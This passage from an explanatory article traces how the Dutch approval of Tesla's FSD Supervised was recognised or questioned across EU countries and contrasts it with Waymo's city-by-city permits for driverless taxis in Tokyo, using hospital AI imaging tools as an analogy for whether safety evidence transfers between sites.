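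According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months and carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own on test tracks and public roads, some in extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. The test distribution was thus European driving in general, and the claim concerned the car and its driver together, compared with other cars and their drivers. RDW did not publish the data. Its general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (*Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, 2026).

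Tesla had far more driving data from the United States, but these could not simply be added. Just Auto reports that RDW pointed out that European cars run different software, which is not directly comparable with the American version. In the pfd formula, both F and P differed.

After approval, RDW required monthly instead of yearly reports from Tesla. It wrote after a parliamentary debate on 16 June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no relevant incidents. If the kilometres were independent, that record would support a rate below one relevant incident per 8 million kilometres, with 95% confidence. But the record came from a flat country in spring and early summer, with drivers who could correct the system's mistakes. RDW also does not define "relevant" in its explanation.

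### What the other countries answered

Several countries quickly accepted the Dutch result. Lithuania was the first to follow, in May, and Slovenia became the sixth EU country to clear the system, without doing its own tests, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. Mutual recognition is supposed to work this way, and statistically it resembles testing at one hospital and counting those cases in full as evidence for every other hospital.

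Estonia accepted the system despite worries about speeding, because drivers remain responsible, according to Just Auto. Driver responsibility explains much of the readiness to accept a foreign approval, but drivers' ability to step in also varies between sites, since a hands-off driver has less time to react on ice than on a dry road. Belgium and Denmark recognised the approval on 10 June. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) notes that the Danish motoring association said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

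Other authorities asked whether the Dutch evidence applied to their own roads. In emails that Reuters obtained, a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and Nordic regulators wondered how the system would handle moose. A Swedish official was surprised that it allowed speeding. Some comments were favourable, and a Danish regulator praised the system's driving in Copenhagen's rush hour.

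Finland gave the most detailed account of its checks. Traficom looked at conditions in which Finnish driving differs from the average, or in which a local habit might make a feature more dangerous:

- On slippery roads at higher speeds, a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to find it while it may be turning.
- On two-way roads with bends and hills, a system that relies on cameras may not see far enough to overtake safely.
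- Drivers could let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, and speeding is already very common in Finland.
- Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular condition inspections, so wear might go unnoticed.

Traficom's overall view was positive. Tesla's own drivers had tested the system in Finland for several years, and tests and experience elsewhere suggested that it could cope with difficult weather. The agency did not quantify the remaining differences, so its review resembles the "no worse" judgement about a new site more than a calculation. Like a small hospital, Finland will not soon produce much evidence from ordinary use, because only about 6,500 Finnish cars can run the system, a sixth of the number already using it in the Netherlands in June.

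In response to the objections, Tesla cut the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%, and RDW approved the change in early November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now also resets to zero whenever the car restarts (EconoTimes, 2026, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*). Finland recognised the approval on 10 November, but Traficom warned that snow, slush and road grime can interfere with the system.

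The objection about speeding was comparatively easy to meet because Tesla could change one setting for all of Europe. The objections about ice and overtaking on winding roads are harder to meet because improvement depends on how the learned system behaves and how quickly drivers take over.

The larger countries took longer. Germany's transport minister backed fast EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). By late November nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch, and Italy was the most populous of them (Reuters, 2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*). The committee had not voted at two earlier meetings and had moved the next one from 1 to 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still wanted further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

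France first opposed the system and said in September that it would run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister announced that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and deal quickly with feedback from French drivers. Such monitoring would add a local check to a European approval, much as repeated local validation would in a hospital.

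Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals. The result would therefore apply to both Finland and Portugal, even though the two countries raised different questions. If the EU approves, Traficom expects it to adapt its rules over about two years, which would open the technology to all manufacturers, not only Tesla.

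### Permission city by city

Driverless taxis follow a different model. In *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (September 2026), Waymo says that it operates in 15 American cities and has been preparing in Tokyo since 2025. Its cars there drive themselves, supervised by crew from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. Starting a driverless service in 2027 depends on approval from national and local authorities and on further validation of the technology and the joint operations. The service would begin with a small fleet and grow gradually to about 100 vehicles.

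In Japan, the transport ministry approves an automated vehicle for stated driving conditions, and the prefecture's public safety commission then decides whether an operator may run a particular driverless service in that prefecture. California's permits also specify where and in what conditions a company's driverless cars may operate, so a company needs further approval to extend its area.

Waymo still uses its American record as evidence, describing its service as over 15 times safer than human drivers, and it applies the same safety framework in Tokyo. That comparison with American drivers does not predict the result in Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left and, according to Waymo, there are narrow neighbourhood roads and dense crowds. Local validation can test how the cars handle these conditions, but a fleet of about 100 taxis will take a long time to provide much evidence on serious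 crashes.

The two models exist partly because a private car can cross a border within an hour of leaving home. heise noted that, after the first approval, a Dutch owner would probably have had to switch off Tesla's system at the border. A taxi fleet stays within a mapped area, so an authority can judge it against that area.

An imaging tool also stays where the hospital installs it, so by that reasoning it should be licensed for each hospital, as a driverless taxi is for each city. But the United States has about 6,000 hospitals and the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, so no agency could examine every combination. Waymo needs decisions for only a few dozen cities. If anyone checks an imaging tool against a particular hospital's profile, it will have to be the hospital or the manufacturer.
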